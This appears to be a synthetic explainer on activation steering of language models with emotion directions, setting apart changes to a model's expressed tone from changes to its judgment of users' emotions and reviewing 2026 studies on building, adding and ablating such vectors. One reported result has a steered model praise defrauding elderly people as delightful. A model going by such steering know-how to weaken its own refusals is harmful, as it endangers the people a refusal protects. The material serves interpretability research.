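# Steering a language model's tone versus changing its judgment of other people's emotions

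## The two effects an emotion direction can have

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding a vector to its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it runs. It needs no retraining and no change to the prompt. Researchers can compute such a vector from examples of one emotion, such as sad stories or angry comments. This vector is called an emotion direction, or in many papers an emotion vector. Adding it can change the model's expressed tone, which is the emotion a reader perceives in the style of the model's reply. It can also change the model's emotion judgment, which is the emotion the model assigns to a user, a character or a depicted person.

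Suppose a user writes, "I got the job! I start on Monday and I can't stop smiling." A researcher adds a "sad" direction to the model's activations and lets the model reply. In a fresh run with the same direction added, she shows the model the same message and asks for one word naming the writer's emotion. Without steering, the model replies warmly and labels the emotion "happy". With steering, four results are possible (the replies here are invented).

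| | The model labels the user "happy" | The model labels the user "sad" |
|---|---|---|
| **The reply does not sound sad** | No effect. Reply: "Congratulations! What will you be doing there?" Label: happy | Judgment only. Reply: "Congratulations! Who will you be working with?" Label: sad |
| **The reply sounds sad** | Tone only. Reply: "Congratulations. Monday comes round so quickly, and then it is gone." Label: happy | Both. Reply: "A new place can be a lonely thing. I hope the smiling lasts." Label: sad |

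An intervention has a one-sided effect if it changes the model's tone but not its judgment of the user's emotions, or its judgment but not its tone. A judgment-only effect is the easiest to miss, because the replies keep the same tone and anyone who reads only them will conclude that the steering failed. A test on a single cheerful message can't show that the judgment changed. If the steered model labels that message "sad", it may be reading this user differently, or it may have a label bias and answer "sad" to every message, whoever wrote it.

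### How researchers build, add and remove a direction

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector called an embedding. Each layer in turn takes the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. At any depth, the vector is therefore the sum of the original embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

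Steering works because of this additive structure. A researcher's vector is added to the sum just as a layer's output is, and it stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens, can also carry the vector's information to later tokens, so a vector added while the model processes the user's message can affect the reply.

To find a "sad" direction, a researcher runs the model on many sad texts, records the residual stream at one layer and averages the recordings. She does the same for a set of comparison texts and subtracts:

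d = (average activation on sad texts) − (average activation on comparison texts)

Dividing d by its length gives v, a direction of length 1. Most of what the two sets have in common cancels out, leaving their differences, including accidental ones in topic or text length. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, built eight directions this way from 7,417 Reddit comments, each with a single emotion label. For each emotion, they subtracted the average of the other seven class means from that emotion's mean, so their sadness direction points away from a mixture of joy, love, excitement, gratitude, anger, fear and disgust.

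Steering then replaces each activation h with a shifted one:

h ← h + s·ρ·v

Here ρ is the mean activation norm, the typical length of h at that layer, and s is the steering strength. With ρ = 40 and s = 0.05, the researcher adds a vector of length 2. If h had a component of 1 along the sad direction, that component becomes 3, and the components at right angles to it don't change. A negative s moves h in the opposite direction.

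The factor ρ matters in practice because, as *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026) explains, an unscaled offset can destabilize the text in one task and have a negligible influence in another. Khan and colleagues scaled the added vector to 1, 2.5 or 5 percent of each token's own norm, whereas Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, scaled it relative to the average norm over a large dataset. A strength of 0.05 therefore doesn't add quite the same amount in both papers.

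Directional ablation removes the direction instead:

h ← h − (h·v)v

The dot product h·v measures how much of h lies along v, and subtracting that amount leaves h with a component of zero along v. In the numerical example, the component goes from 1 to 0. This method has no adjustable strength, but Khan and colleagues used a more general version that removes an adjustable fraction of h's component in the whole space spanned by their eight directions.

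If a direction's component is removed at only one layer, later layers can put it back. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), which studies divergent response modes rather than emotion, therefore took a direction from layer 40 and projected it out at all 80 layers. It also removed a random direction as a control. In the first half of the experiment, removing the random direction changed 42 of 50 completions but left the behavior under study intact, so a change in wording alone doesn't show that the behavior has changed.

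Addition tests whether a direction is sufficient to produce an effect, while ablation tests whether the model needs the direction for something it already does. The cheerful message is suitable only for the addition test. To learn whether the model relies on its sad direction to recognize sadness, the researcher has to remove the direction and check whether the model still correctly labels messages from sad people.

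### Tone, judgment and self-report

The table leaves out a third outcome, in which the steered model might answer "sad" when asked how it feels. Such self-reports should be counted separately. Three more invented replies to the user with the new job each show one outcome without the other two. "Congratulations. Monday, and then all the Mondays after it" sounds sad but attributes sadness to nobody. "You seem really sad about this! Let's plan something fun before Monday!" attributes sadness to the user in a cheerful tone. "I feel sad today. For Monday, bring your ID and your bank details" attributes sadness to the model but is otherwise flat in tone.

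A search for the word "sad" would find the second and third replies but miss the first. An emotion classifier, which receives only the text, might score all three as sad.

Published experiments differ in which outcome they measure. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) steered models toward six emotions on 50 factual and subjective prompts, and counted a reply as a success when an outside classifier gave the target emotion a score above 0.5. This test measured tone and did not ask the models what anyone else was feeling. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) instead measured how reliably steering shifted the model's emotion classification toward a target label, which is much closer to measuring judgment. The success rate exceeded 80 percent for most emotions. Both outcomes count as successful emotion steering, but neither result shows how the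 same model would have done on the other test.

An emotion direction can also change the model's self-report and its judgment of others at the same time. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) kept the image and the intervention fixed and changed only whether the question was about the person in the picture, the assistant, or a third party not in the image. The injected emotion rose most in answers about the person in the picture, but answers about the other two changed as well. An experimenter who had asked only about the assistant would have found a changed self-report, but could not have distinguished it from a general tendency to attribute that emotion to anyone. A self-report, steered or not, is generated text and does not establish that the model feels anything.

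*Detection ≠ Reliable Control* (Jisun, 2026) separates two qualities of an emotional-support reply: resonance, which is sharing the other person's feeling, and recognition, which is communicating an inferred understanding of their experience. Adding the resonance direction to Qwen2.5-7B raised a classifier's affective score by 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 2, about 26 percent of the natural gap between replies to emotional and neutral prompts. Adding the recognition direction did not raise that score in any of the three models tested. It is unclear whether it changed the understanding that replies communicate, because the classifier was too coarse to detect such small differences.

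Both qualities are properties of the reply, and Jisun says explicitly that recognition in this sense is not emotion classification. "That must mean so much to you" reads as understanding even if the model would mislabel the user's emotion when asked directly. Testing the model's judgment requires a direct question with a checkable answer.

### Why the difference matters

If the sad direction makes replies mournful, then the later layers use that direction, or something it feeds into, to select words. This result does not show that the model also uses the direction to infer what a user feels.

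Jisun offers some evidence that a direction could control a model's writing without controlling how it reads emotions. One recognition direction came from activations recorded after the model had processed a counseling exchange and before it had written anything. Another came from the tokens of the replies. The cosine between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, was between 0.13 and 0.20 in the three models. Both directions concern how much understanding a reply communicates, not which emotion label a user gets, so the result is only suggestive for judgment.

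A classifier may be able to recover emotional information from a model's activations even when the model depends on that information only slightly. Khan and colleagues trained probes, which are small classifiers that take activations as input, on scores along their eight emotion directions. The probes told positive tweets from negative ones with 88.66 percent accuracy in a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters and 90.70 percent in one with three billion. But when the researchers removed the emotion space, the models' own accuracy fell by only 2.39 and 1.10 percentage points more, respectively, than after a random removal of matched size. The test was exploratory and covered only positive versus negative sentiment, which is a coarser task than naming an emotion.

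The second reason is practical. *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which about 13 percent of US adolescents and young adults had used language models for mental health advice, rising to 22 percent among those aged 18 to 21. The developer of a support chatbot might find its replies too agitated and add a "calm" direction, and reviewers might approve the new replies. A user then writes that she has hardly slept or eaten for a week. The chatbot answers gently whether the direction changed only its tone or its judgment too, but in the first case it still registers her distress, and in the second it treats her as someone who is fine. Reviewers could give both replies the same rating for tone.

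Even unsteered models vary widely in how well they recognize psychological crises. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from 2025, and accuracy on the Chinese items ranged from 33.89 percent for GLM-4.5 to 77.22 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model is accurate enough to remain reliable if steering makes it somewhat worse. To check for such a change, a developer could use a prompt from *Lost in Delusion* (2026) that has the model rate the severity of the user's distress, with reasons and a confidence level, before it replies. The developer could then compare the ratings for the same conversations with and without the calm direction.

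*Disentangling Emotion Understanding and Generation in Large Language Models* (Jafari, Lefever and Hoste, 2026) benchmarks emotion understanding, defined as identifying emotions from text, separately from emotion generation, defined as producing text that conveys a specific emotion. Across five models, the scores for understanding and for internal consistency had an average correlation of 95 percent, while the generation score correlated with them at only 73 percent. Five models is a small sample, and a 73 percent correlation is too high to treat the two abilities as independent.

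Lv and colleagues found a sharper split between understanding emotions and responding in emotional dialogue. On the English items, GPT-5 had the second-highest average for recognizing and reasoning about emotions, at 53.78 percent, but ranked eighth of nine models in emotional dialogue. Kimi-K2 ranked first in dialogue with an average of 46.89 percent. Lubrano and colleagues also report that the rankings of eleven models on emotion recognition and response quality were largely independent. That result deserves somewhat less weight because their strictest recognition score barely distinguished the models, and a ranking that is mostly noise would show little correlation with response quality even if the two abilities were related.

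These comparisons justify measuring both outcomes, but they compare different models. Two models can differ widely in both skills even if each uses a single sadness direction to recognize sadness in text and to express it. Testing whether a model does this requires intervening inside that model and measuring both its tone and its judgment of other people's emotions.

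## Choosing the examples from which the direction is built

The examples used to build an emotion direction determine what it can represent, which may differ from what their label suggests even when the label is correct. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a direction that tracks an emotion a speaker feels but hides. They had a model write dialogues such as one in which Cameron, privately desperate after losing a promotion, discusses the news calmly with a coworker. The dialogues covered 15 emotions, with 100 dialogues for each of the 210 pairings of a hidden emotion with a displayed one. The "angry" vector from these dialogues had a very low cosine similarity with the "angry" vector from ordinary stories, and it activated on statements such as "I am not angry". The researchers concluded that it represents the deflection of anger rather than hidden anger.

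For an experiment on tone and judgment, the most important features of the examples are whose emotion the label describes and whose words the model is processing when the researcher records its activations. The examples can be stories, replies the model writes under instruction, texts it only reads, or dialogues between two speakers.

### Stories about a character who feels the emotion

Sofroniew and colleagues computed their main vectors in five steps, using stories that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, wrote and then processed.

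1. They listed 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and 100 topics, such as "A neighbor wants to install a fence".
2. For each emotion and topic, the model wrote 12 stories of about a paragraph, or 205,200 in all. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and circumstances.
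3. They recorded the residual stream at every layer and averaged it over each story from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
4. They averaged these recordings over the 1,200 stories for each emotion and subtracted the mean over all emotions.
5. They ran the model on emotionally neutral dialogues and found the principal components of its activations, which are the directions along which those activations vary most. They kept enough components to explain 50 percent of the variance and removed them from every emotion vector.

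If m(e) is the average activation for emotion e, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the neutral components, steps 4 and 5 are:

v(e) = m(e) − (average of m over all 171 emotions)

v(e) ← v(e) − Σⱼ (v(e)·pⱼ) pⱼ

The second line is the same operation as directional ablation, applied to the emotion vector instead of the model's activations.

Crossing topics with emotions protects against the most obvious confound, which is topic. If the sad stories had more funerals than the happy ones, the sad direction would partly represent funerals. Because every topic occurs equally often under every emotion, its average contribution cancels in step 4. Subtracting the mean over all emotions gives the same direction as Khan and colleagues' subtraction of the mean of the other emotions, but the resulting vector is slightly shorter. Step 5 appears to matter less. Sofroniew and colleagues report that it reduced some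 token-to-token fluctuation, but that their qualitative findings held without it.

Stories make it hard to separate tone from judgment because the character's emotion and the tone of the writing vary together in almost every example. A paragraph about a grieving man, for instance, is usually sad to read. If a direction built from stories later changes both the model's tone and its judgment, the model may use one representation for both, or the direction may be the sum of two separate ones that occurred together in the stories. Sofroniew and colleagues found that their vectors activated most strongly on the parts of a story that matter for inferring or expressing the emotion. This is good evidence that the vectors don't just track the plot, but the same phrases often both express the emotion and let a reader infer it.

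### Replies written under an instruction to express the emotion

To get closer to expressed tone, a researcher can collect neutral requests, such as a question about train times, and instruct the model to answer each one as a sad speaker would, then as an angry speaker, and so on for other emotions. She records activations on the replies, averages them for each emotion, and subtracts the mean over all emotions from each average. The label then describes the style of the model's own words, and nobody else in the example needs to have the emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues note that some research on emotional expression, including the emotion-circuits study by Wang and colleagues, looks for what drives emotion in a model's output and not merely for how the model represents emotion in its input.

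The requests have to be emotionally neutral. If sad users get the sad replies, the user's emotion varies with the tone of the reply, and the direction will contain both.

The instruction to sound sad is also a confound. It remains in the context while the model writes, and attention can carry information from the word "sad" to every token of the reply, so the direction may partly represent the instruction itself. A researcher can check this by deleting the instruction, running the same replies through the model again after the original requests, and recomputing the direction. If the cosine similarity between the two directions is near 1, the instruction contributed little.

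### Texts that the model only reads

A third recipe uses existing texts, so the model doesn't have to write any. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) starts from GoEmotions, a public dataset of 211,225 short texts with labels for 27 emotions and a neutral class. The researchers kept the texts with exactly one emotion label, recorded the activation at the last token of each, and subtracted the neutral mean from the mean for each emotion. Because the model only has to process text, the recipe also works for base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions.

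Although the model only reads other people's words in this recipe, the resulting direction does not necessarily isolate its judgment of their emotions, because a language model predicts the next token whenever it reads. At the end of an angry comment, its activations reflect both an assessment of the writer and preparation to continue in the writer's voice. Sun and colleagues used this recipe to build emotion vectors, from which they derived an axis running from unpleasant to pleasant. Steering along that axis changed the tone of generated text by up to about 0.75 points in either direction on a five-point scale.

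The choice of texts can reduce this overlap. Most labeled comments express the writer's own emotion. A researcher studying judgment could instead use texts that report another person's feelings in a flat tone, such as "My brother has not left his room since the funeral" (an invented example). She should also check how the texts end. If she records only one token per text, a surplus of exclamation marks at the end of the "excited" texts can directly affect the direction.

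### Dialogues in which each speaker has an independent emotion

Sofroniew and colleagues also built a dataset in which two speakers' emotions vary separately. They had a model write dialogues of six to ten exchanges between a person and an AI assistant, with an emotion drawn at random for each speaker. For example, an excited person might talk to a melancholy assistant. As in the stories, the dialogues had to make both emotions evident without naming them.

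The researchers could then sort the same recordings in two ways. Grouping the assistant's turns by the assistant's emotion gives an "angry" average that includes a mix of human emotions, which roughly cancel out. If the same turns are grouped by the human's emotion, the assistant's emotions cancel out instead, giving a different "angry" average. Doing the same with the human's turns completes a two-by-two grid.

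| Turns recorded | Grouped by the human's emotion | Grouped by the assistant's emotion |
|---|---|---|
| **Human's turns** | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| **Assistant's turns** | Other speaker | Present speaker |

For a given emotion, the present-speaker direction from the human's turns was highly similar to the one from the assistant's turns. The two other-speaker directions were also highly similar to each other. But the present-speaker and other-speaker directions were nearly orthogonal, even when they came from the same tokens.

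The researchers found no notable directions specific to the human or to the assistant. When they replaced the two roles with generic character names, they got much the same vectors, whether the transcripts were bare or framed as a story the assistant was telling. So in these dialogues, the model's representation depends on who is currently speaking, not on which speaker is the AI.

The story vectors were closer to the present-speaker directions than to the other-speaker ones. The story and present-speaker vectors also gave similar readings on prompts that implied emotions without naming them (a mean R² of 0.66 across emotions), but they agreed much less for "calm" and "loving".

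Suppose the present-speaker and other-speaker "sad" directions have a cosine of 0.05. Adding a vector of length 2 along the first then changes the component along the second by 0.1. A researcher who adds a story vector while the model writes its reply is therefore mostly changing the present speaker's emotion, and may cause little change along the direction that represents the user's. If the model's judgment of the user's emotion stays the same, she has not shown that this judgment is hard to steer.

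In an appendix, Sofroniew and colleagues tested the other-speaker directions from the assistant's turns. They greeted the model with "Hi, Claude." and steered for up to 50 tokens. The present-speaker "afraid" vector produced a frightened reply that included "I don't know what to do," while the other-speaker "afraid" vector produced "You're safe." The other-speaker "angry" vector produced an apology to the user, and the "nervous" one produced "Don't worry, I'm here to help."

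These replies presuppose an emotion that the user never showed, as one would expect if the vector had changed the model's judgment of the user. But nobody asked the steered model what the user felt, and its tone also became soothing or apologetic. The other-speaker "angry" vector might simply make the model apologetic. When the researchers compared the two sets of vectors, the present-speaker vectors closest to the other-speaker "angry" vector were "sorry", "guilty" and "docile", with cosines of 0.355, 0.338 and 0.332. The "sorry" direction accounts for only about 13 percent of the "angry" vector's squared length, but a small push toward "sorry" may be enough to start an apology.

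Not every emotion gave an interpretable result. For example, the other-speaker "surprised" vector led the model to welcome the user to a luxury car dealership. The researchers limited their first geometric comparison to six emotions with clear behavioral effects.

They also point out that although the prompts assigned emotions at random, the model that wrote the dialogues may have followed the prompts better when the pair of emotions seemed natural. If it wrote apologetic assistants more convincingly than cheerful ones when the human was angry, the other-speaker "angry" average would contain extra apology. Anyone reusing this method could have raters label both speakers in a sample of dialogues, discard the dialogues that don't match their assigned pair, and keep equal numbers of each pair.

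### What better separation between emotions means

Only one of these studies, *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026), directly compares extraction methods. Jeong built vectors for 20 emotions in two ways. In generation-based extraction, the model wrote ten stories per emotion, and Jeong took the activation at the midpoint of each. In comprehension-based extraction, the model processed three prewritten passages per emotion, and Jeong took the activation at the last token. Both methods used the middle layer and subtracted a neutral mean.

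Jeong then averaged the cosines between all pairs of emotion vectors. A lower average means the emotions are better separated.

| Model | Generation | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B, instruction-tuned | 0.357 | 0.665 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | 0.441 | 0.596 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.493 | 0.606 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.442 | 0.601 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 0.633 | 0.668 |
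| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.531 | 0.630 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.439 | 0.597 |

Generation gave better separation in all seven comparisons, by 0.147 on average. The consistency is impressive, but the cause is unclear because the methods differ in token position and number of texts as well as in whether the model wrote the texts. The significance test adds little evidence. Jeong ran it only on SmolLM2, comparing ten values from one method with three from the other. Jeong computed each value with one text left out, so the values share most of their texts and are not independent. The reported p of 0.007 is also the smallest possible for groups of ten and three, so it shows only that the two groups did not overlap.

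Another problem is that subtracting a neutral mean puts any random error in that mean into all 20 vectors. If emotion made no difference and the neutral mean were as noisy as the emotion means, two vectors would still have a cosine of about 0.5, because the shared error would make up half of each vector's squared length. This could partly explain why the comprehension scores fall in a narrow range, from 0.596 to 0.668.

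The choice of baseline also bears on Jeong's claim that Anthropic's method does not carry over to small models. Jeong makes this claim because no model gave a negative cosine between opposites such as "happy" and "sad". But Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the mean over emotions, which makes the vectors sum to zero, so the dot products between different emotions must be negative on average. Jeong's vectors have no such constraint, so the comparison confounds model size with how the vectors were computed.

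Even if one method separated emotions clearly better than the other, that would not show that generation vectors control tone and comprehension vectors control judgment. The mean cosine compares vectors for different emotions, such as "sad" and "angry", within one method. It does not compare the "sad" vectors from generation and comprehension, and Jeong reports no cosine between them. Separation can also change while the differences between emotions stay the same. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. Adding (2, 2) to both gives (3, 2) and (2, 3), which have a cosine of 0.92 but the same difference. Only steering with both the generation and comprehension vectors could show whether they have different functions.

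### How much the direction depends on the writer

Stories written by a model reflect its habits. Sofroniew and colleagues print five sample "nervous" stories, and in two of them a character wipes sweaty palms on a pair of jeans. The same detail appears in one of the "guilty" stories and one of the "desperate" ones. Subtracting the mean over 171 emotions removes only part of such a habit if it is common in the stories for some emotions and absent from those for others.

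van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, tested the effect of the writer directly. Two small open-weight models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each wrote nine stories for each of the 171 emotions, and each model then processed both collections. The researchers computed the first two principal components of the emotion vectors and correlated them with human ratings. The first component tracked valence, meaning how pleasant an emotion is, whoever had written the stories. At the best layer, the correlations ranged from 0.72 to 0.83.

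The second component should track arousal, which separates agitated emotions from quiet ones, but how well it did so depended heavily on which model wrote the stories. The best correlations in the two models were 0.17 and 0.21 with Apertus's stories, and 0.45 and 0.41 with Gemma's. Both models did better on Gemma's stories, so the gap can't be explained by each model handling its own prose best. van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma's stories contain more cues to arousal, but they have not analyzed the texts. Chance could also explain the gap, since nine stories per emotion is a small sample. A chance difference between the two collections would show up in both models because both processed the same texts.

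A larger collection of examples still depends on its writer if a single model writes all of it. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new stories and ran them through the base model gemma-2-27b. The core geometric results reappeared, except for arousal, which matched the original only under some conditions. Hollowell describes the recovered structure as the base model's representation of "Claude-rendered emotion". Much of that structure, except for arousal, was already present in the token embeddings, before any layer had combined words with their context. Happy and sad vectors that are neatly arranged are therefore weak evidence that the method used to build them has captured what a character feels.

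The simplest protection in a steering experiment is to compute the direction separately from two collections of examples by different writers, preferably including at least one human, and report the cosine similarity between the two directions. None of these three studies shows how much changing the writer alters the effects of steering.

### Which examples to use for which question

The examples should match the outcome that the experimenter wants to change, and each choice needs its own check.

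| Question | Examples | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Can a direction change how the model's replies sound? | Replies to neutral requests under an instruction, or present-speaker turns | Recompute the direction with the instruction deleted |
| Can a direction change which emotion the model assigns to a user it is answering? | Other-speaker directions from dialogues | Confirm that both speakers show their assigned emotions |
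| Does the model need a direction to recognize emotion in a text? | Labeled texts of the same kind as the test items, but not the items themselves | Balance topics, lengths and endings across emotions |
| Does a general representation of an emotion affect both tone and judgment? | Stories with every topic under every emotion | Repeat with stories by another writer |

These matches are starting points, because the examples used to build a direction do not determine its effect. Sun and colleagues' reading-only vectors yielded an axis that changed tone, and Sofroniew and colleagues' other-speaker vectors changed the style of the replies.

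An experimenter should build directions from at least two kinds of examples, because a one-sided effect from a single kind has two explanations. Suppose a sadness direction built from stories makes the model's replies mournful but doesn't change how it labels the user's emotions. The model may handle tone and judgment separately, or the stories may have captured mainly the present speaker's sadness, in which case a different direction would have changed the labels. The experimenter can check by steering at the same strength with a direction built from examples of the other speaker's sadness. If the labels change, the test is evidently sensitive enough, and the story direction left them unchanged because of the choice of examples. If the labels still don't change, she can rule out that the result is peculiar to stories, but she doesn't know whether the model's judgment resists steering or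 her test is too coarse.

The two recipes should differ in whose emotion the label describes and in as little else as possible. They should use the same number of texts, the same writer, the same baseline and, where possible, the same token positions. Jeong's comparison changed several of these at once, so its seven results, though consistent, don't show which change was responsible.

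## Choosing the tokens and layers to steer

A direction built from the right examples can still fail to change the model's judgment if the researcher adds it at the wrong tokens or layer. The choice of tokens and the choice of layer can each cause steering to change only the model's tone or only its judgment.

### What a change at one token can reach

A language model's activations form a grid, with one column for each token and one row for each layer. Models that generate text use causal attention, in which each token can draw on itself and on earlier tokens but never on later ones. If h(p, ℓ) is the activation at position p after layer ℓ, then

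h(p, ℓ+1) = F(h(1, ℓ), h(2, ℓ), …, h(p, ℓ))

where F stands for everything the next layer computes. A vector added at position p and layer ℓ can therefore affect only position p and later positions, and only at higher layers. The one way around the limit on layers is through the text. The model converts its top activation into a word, and that word enters at the bottom of the next column. If steering makes a reply begin with "Sadly", the word affects every layer from then on, just as if someone had typed it.

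Suppose a user writes "I got the job!" and the researcher adds a sad direction only to the tokens of the model's reply. At each reply token, attention computes a query and compares it with a key stored for every earlier token. The better a key matches, the more of the value stored with it is added to the reply token's representation. Steering a reply token changes its query but leaves the message's keys and values unchanged. Steering the message tokens changes their keys and values in the layers above, so every later token attends to an altered representation of the message.

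Steering can change the model's judgment of an emotion even when it leaves the stored representation of the message intact. A steered query can attend to different parts of the message, and the remaining layers can turn the same information into a different label.

A researcher who wants to steer the model's whole answer has to start at the last token of the prompt, because the model predicts each token from the activation at the one before it. If she starts at the first generated token, the model has already chosen that token, so steering can't change a one-word emotion label but can still change almost all of a hundred-word reply. She would then find an effect on tone alone, but it would be an artifact of her steering code.

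### A four-cell design

The researcher can separate the two routes by turning steering on or off independently while the model processes the message and while it generates the answer.

| Steer the message? | Steer the answer? | What the cell isolates |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The model's ordinary tone and labels, including its ordinary mistakes |
| Yes | No | Effects that pass through the stored record of the message |
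| No | Yes | Effects on how the model looks up an intact record and chooses its words |
| Yes | Yes | The combined effect, for comparison with the sum of the two separate effects |

This design follows from the architecture, but no published experiment appears to have tested all four cells and measured both tone and judgment.

A researcher would run each combination of tokens and layers twice, once letting the model reply to the user's message and once asking it which emotion the user feels. The question should come after the message. Later tokens can't affect earlier ones, so the message then has the same activations in both runs, and the researcher can process it once, save the keys and values, and start both runs from copies of them. If the question came first, it would change the message's activations before any steering took place.

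If the label changes when a researcher steers only the message, then altering the model's representation of the message was enough to change the label. The result is harder to interpret if the label changes only when she steers the answer, because the direction may simply make the word "sad" more likely. When Sofroniew and colleagues projected their "sad" vector directly onto the model's vocabulary, the highest-scoring words included "grief", "tears" and "lonely".

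Choosing whether to steer the message or the answer does not by itself separate judgment from tone. In one experiment, Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 choose between pairs of activities drawn from a list of 64. They steered only the tokens describing half of the activities, in the middle layers and at a strength of 0.5. The "blissful" vector raised those activities' Elo scores (ratings computed from the pairwise choices) by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303.

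The researchers then asked the model to describe activities while they steered the description in the prompt. With the "blissful" vector at a strength of 0.1, the model still refused to help defraud elderly people. At 0.3, it called the fraud "a delightful and heartwarming activity". Steering only the text the model read changed both its evaluation of the activity and the tone of its answer.

At 0.5, the answer still sounded delighted but no longer mentioned fraud. A steered model that mislabels a user's emotion may likewise have lost information about what the user wrote. The researcher can check by asking the model a factual question about the same message, such as when the new job starts.

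The right direction also depends on where it is applied. If the model represents speakers as Claude Sonnet 4.5 appears to, changing the emotion it attributes to the user requires a present-speaker direction on the user's message and an other-speaker direction on the assistant's answer. Using a present-speaker direction on both would change the emotion attributed to the user during the message, but the assistant's emotion during the answer. In models that accept images, the image tokens can be steered instead of the message.

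### The end of the message and the start of the reply

Emotion vectors give different readings in the user's message and just before the reply, even without steering. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages to which a sensible reply should express a different emotion from the user's. One user dismisses chest pains that have lasted for weeks, and another plans to drive through the night after 24 hours without sleep. They measured the vectors at the period near the end of the message and at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. The correlation between the two sets of measurements was only 0.11. In all eight cases, the "loving" vector was substantially more active at the colon.

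They then let the model write the first 20 tokens of each reply. Readings at the colon correlated at 0.87 with the average reading over the reply, versus 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message. The colon is therefore an especially promising place to steer tone, and an experimenter who leaves it out may underestimate the effect on tone as well as on a one-word label.

The correlation of 0.11 would probably be higher in ordinary conversation, because the researchers chose messages where the two emotions should differ. It probably also comes from a different set of readings than the other two figures. If all three came from the same readings, correlations of 0.11 and 0.87 would limit the third to about 0.586. The third could reach that limit only if the readings at the period and the colon together predicted the reply perfectly.

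Readings on the user's message track more than the user's feelings. In another test, a user reported feeling great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol. With the larger dose, the "terrified" vector was more active in the later layers while the model was still processing the user's cheerful words. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret this as the model's assessment of the situation. Steering the message with such a vector could therefore make the situation seem more dangerous without making the user seem more afraid.

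The model also appears to retrieve people's emotions when they become relevant. The researchers wrote 16 texts that described two people with different emotions and then referred back to each person. At a word such as "her", the vector for that person's emotion became active in the later layers, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. The researchers also trained a classifier to identify a speaker's emotion at every token, whether or not the speaker was expressing it. It was correct for 39 to 83 percent of held-out dialogues, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 6.7 percent by chance. But in ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so the researchers doubted that it had found a lasting emotional state. If the model does rely on retrieval, steering the message tokens changes the information available to retrieve,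 and steering the answer tokens can change how the model retrieves it.

Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, followed emotional information from the message to the reply in a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They first trained probes on descriptions of situations labeled with ten emotions. The probes were most accurate in the middle layers, roughly 8 to 17 of 28. At layer 11, the probe identified 63.6 percent of the emotions in held-out texts, compared with 54.6 percent for a classifier based on word frequencies.

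The model then wrote 200 short replies to new messages. As it wrote, only 5.8 percent of its attention went to the user's message. Within the message, tokens related to the user's emotion received 1.89 times as much attention as the others, and attention to them was strongest in layers 10 to 15. The researchers acknowledge that attention weights do not measure influence. The comparison tokens also include words such as "the", so the ratio may partly reflect greater attention to content words in general.

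Bollepally and colleagues also measured how closely the message and the reply aligned with the direction for the user's emotion. The average cosine fell from 0.239 for the message to 0.125 for the reply. It fell most for furious users, by 0.269, and rose by 0.070 for grateful ones. A good listener would produce roughly this pattern by responding warmly to gratitude without matching a furious person's anger. The fall for furious users does not show that the model had stopped representing their anger.

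The attention result matters most for steering. If later tokens collect emotional information from the message mainly in layers 10 to 15, a vector added to the message tokens at layer 20 comes too late to affect most of them. A researcher who steers at layer 20 might then wrongly conclude that the model's judgment is hard to steer.

### Detecting emotion and naming it

Models may also detect that a text is emotional at an earlier layer than the one where they identify the emotion. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, calls the first step affect reception and the second emotion categorization. Both steps concern how a model reads a text, not the tone of its reply.

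Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 short scenes covering eight emotions without using emotion words. In one, a kitchen table is set for two, with a cold coffee on it and a small urn across from a woman's seat. Another 96 scenes were emotionally neutral. Keeman ran the texts through six Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and trained probes at each layer. The probes were scored by the area under the ROC curve, which for two classes is the probability that a probe ranks a random emotional text above a random neutral one.

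Probes separated emotional scenes from neutral ones almost perfectly, with scores of 0.999 or 1.000. They reached these scores between 9 and 38 percent of the way through the network. Probes for the eight emotions scored between 0.933 and 0.989 on the same scenes, compared with at least 0.999 on texts that contained emotion words. On those texts, the best layer for identifying the emotion was between 52 and 100 percent of the way through.

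Keeman wrote 24 neutral scenes that were as detailed as the emotional ones, to check that the probe wasn't just responding to vivid writing. The probe assigned them an average probability of only 0.04 of being emotional. It is less clear that detection and naming are separate mechanisms. Telling emotional texts from neutral ones is easier than telling eight emotions apart, so a single representation that gradually became sharper would also produce an earlier and higher score on the easier task.

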